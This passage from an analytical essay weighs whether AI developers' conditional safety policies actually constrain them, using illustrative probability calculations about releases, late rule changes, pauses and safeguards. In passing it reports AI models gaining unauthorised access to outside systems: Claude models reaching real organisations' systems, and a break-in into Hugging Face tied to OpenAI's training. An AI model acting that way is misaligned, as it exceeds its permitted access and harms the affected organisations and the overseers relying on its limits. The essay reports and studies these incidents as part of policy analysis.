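| Release after a crossing | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Costly new safeguards | Likely, and finished near the crossing | Likely, which is why no pause was needed | Likely only while the company can afford them |
| Rules loosened just before they apply | Unlikely | No prediction | Likely |
| A crossing with safeguards unfinished | A delay until they are ready | Unknown | A new definition, a lower standard or a short delay |

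More than one of these accounts can be true. A threshold can lead a company to build good safeguards, and the company can still rewrite its policy when it cannot build the next ones, which is close to what Anthropic did.

### How little a release proves

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why the releases are weak evidence of whether conditional policies work. Suppose a developer is either bound by its policy or not bound at all, and an observer initially considers the two equally likely. Suppose also that a bound developer would release 90% of the models that cross a threshold, because the policy is meant to ensure that safeguards are ready, while an unbound developer would release all of them.

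The chance of three releases in a row is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, if the developer is bound, and 1 if it isn't. The observer's confidence that the developer is bound falls by only eight percentage points, to 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 1), or about 42%. It would take 11 releases in a row to bring it below 25%.

The result depends heavily on the 90% figure. If safeguards were often late, so that a bound developer would release at only half of its crossings, the same three releases would cut the observer's confidence to 11%. This may be why people who agree on the facts disagree so much about what they mean. Someone who thinks safeguards are far behind the models will see each release as a broken promise, while someone who thinks companies usually prepare in time will learn almost nothing from it.

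A single model held back would be much stronger evidence than a release. Suppose a developer not bound by its policy would still hold a model back at 2% of threshold crossings, perhaps because of a bug or bad publicity, and a bound developer would do so at 10%. One such case would then raise the probability that the developer is bound from 50% to 83%. The real record is messier, since the crossings came from two companies and each company's earlier safeguards made later ones easier to build.

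### Evidence that separates the readings better

Safeguards with serious drawbacks for the developer are more informative than releases, because a company that cared only about appearances would choose ones with fewer drawbacks. The first practical version of Anthropic's classifiers added nearly a quarter to the computing power needed to run the model, and the company later accepted that Claude Fable 5 would refuse most biology questions at launch. This is good evidence that Anthropic took the threshold seriously, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have stopped if the classifiers had failed.

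OpenAI's biology releases come closer to a natural experiment. It released o3 in April 2025 without the High safeguards and ChatGPT agent in July with them, although the two models performed similarly on most biology tests. So the High label seems to have made a large difference to the protections. But OpenAI may instead have become willing to apply the label once the safeguards were ready, which would fit the sceptics' view just as well. Knowing when OpenAI first doubted that a model was below High, and when it considered its safeguards finished, would help to decide between these explanations.

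The timing of rule changes is also evidence of whether the rules constrain companies. If a company loosens a rule long before it applies and gives its reasons, it may simply have learned something. A change in the last few weeks looks more like relief from an obligation. Anthropic dropped its ASL-4 promise less than eight weeks before it released Opus 4, and narrowed its promise about insiders eight days before the release. Suppose, again for illustration, that a bound developer would make such a late change 10% of the time and an unbound one 40% of the time. One late change would then lower the probability that the developer was bound from 50% to 20%, a bigger shift than three releases produce. Both of Anthropic's changes may have been reasonable, but they still count against the idea that the written rule constrained the company.

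OpenAI explained its autonomy rule even later, in the document released with the first model the rule applied to. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is harder to classify. Before any model had crossed the higher thresholds, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, and Karnofsky argued that waiting until the last possible moment would have sent rivals a worse signal. He has a point about the signal, but changing the policy early meant that nobody would find out whether Anthropic would have kept its promise.

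A fair count of policy changes has to include rules that became stricter, such as the training guidelines OpenAI published after its models broke into Hugging Face. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. They noted that outsiders cannot easily distinguish such weakening from legitimate adaptation without a log of changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic keeps such a log, which is partly why its critics have so much evidence to cite.

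When a developer holds back a model although its policy doesn't require it to, we learn something about the company but much less about the policy. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public even though its policy had no threshold for hacking. That decision makes it more plausible that Anthropic would sometimes give up revenue for safety, but it also makes the policy look less necessary.

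The hacking cases also show no consistent link between having a threshold and showing restraint, although the models and incidents differed too much for a proper comparison. OpenAI had a hacking threshold and released the first model it rated High, while Anthropic had none and held Mythos Preview back. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI interrupted some of its training. Anthropic did not join the pause, but it then searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

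Astra comes closest to testing the pause, because OpenAI's controls were not fully in place when it decided that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI stopped some work and released the model 27 days later. A developer bound by its policy might have done this, but so might one that chose a standard it could meet quickly. Because OpenAI gave up research time, the case is some evidence that its policy bound it, but a long delay without an earlier break-in would have been much stronger evidence.

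Companies could test part of their conditional policies without waiting for another model to reach a risk threshold. Miotti and Wasil proposed regular drills in which regulators would time how long it took to halt a training run or withdraw a model. Stelling and colleagues, who reviewed company policies, found a commitment to regular safety drills in Nvidia's. A drill can show whether staff know how to stop a run and whether the controls work, but not whether executives would give the order with a competitor a month behind them.

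To judge whether conditional policies work, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting the decisions that changed after someone inside or outside the company challenged them. They consider this more informative than counting stops, because a company with working controls should catch most problems before a stop is needed. The count would be especially useful for the precautionary designations, whose announcements give the final decision but usually not the one staff first proposed.

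### What companies might have done anyway

Even if a company set a threshold before it built a safeguard, it might have built the safeguard without the threshold. No frontier developer builds the same models both with and without a policy, so the policy's effect can only be estimated from imperfect comparisons.

Conditional policies can be compared with vaguer promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines eight commitments that 15 companies made in 2023, including promises about security. The update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. The companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights.

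ASL-3's most demanding requirements for Anthropic concerned the security of model weights, and the company said it had added more than 100 controls. This suggests that a specific requirement with a deadline can lead a company to do work that a general promise does not. But Anthropic may already have cared more about security than other companies did, and its models were becoming more valuable to thieves, so it might have added the controls without the requirement.

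Anthropic's hacking filters suggest the opposite. Anthropic had no hacking threshold in 2026, yet it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those filters in the month before it launched Fable 5. By then it evidently did not need a threshold to build expensive safeguards. But it already had the classifier technology, and experience running it, from its work on ASL-3. The biological threshold may therefore have made the hacking filters possible, even though no rule required them. If so, the policy mattered most early on, before Anthropic had the tools or the habit of using them.

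Law cannot directly explain the first designations, because California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, after Anthropic had activated ASL-3 and OpenAI had designated ChatGPT agent as High. Companies may have acted partly to shape the rules they expected. Law has since given the policies more force, but it also exposes a company that writes a precise promise to more legal risk than one that writes "may consider". Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of a company's own framework but does not make clear what counts as a violation.

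Direct government action had a stronger effect than these fines are likely to have. The Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks, while no company's threshold has yet led to the withdrawal of a released model. The order weakens the case that only company policies protect the public from dangerous models, but it was a poor substitute for a policy because nobody had said in advance what would trigger it.

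Liability probably encouraged some of the same safeguards. A developer whose chatbot helped someone make a weapon could expect lawsuits whether or not it had published a threshold. But the threat of damages is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. It also gives developers little reason to pause over a danger that may never arise.

The effect of reputation is harder to separate from the effect of the policies. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation, particularly when it affects hiring or relations with regulators. Karnofsky hoped the policies would work this way, because a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had set for itself. A threshold also gives outsiders a definite standard to hold the company to. So even if a company added safeguards to protect its reputation,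 it doesn't follow that the policy did nothing.

Competition probably encouraged safeguards that customers barely notice and discouraged longer delays. A company selling to banks and hospitals has commercial reasons to prevent scandalous misuse. Once one developer has shown that a filter works cheaply, its rivals also have less excuse for not having one. A long pause offers no such commercial advantage. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the industry must slow its improvement of its most advanced models, and Sam Altman agreed. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the leading developers hold that the pace is too fast and that none of them can slow down alone, although Anthropic and OpenAI had both once published policies that might have required them to do so.
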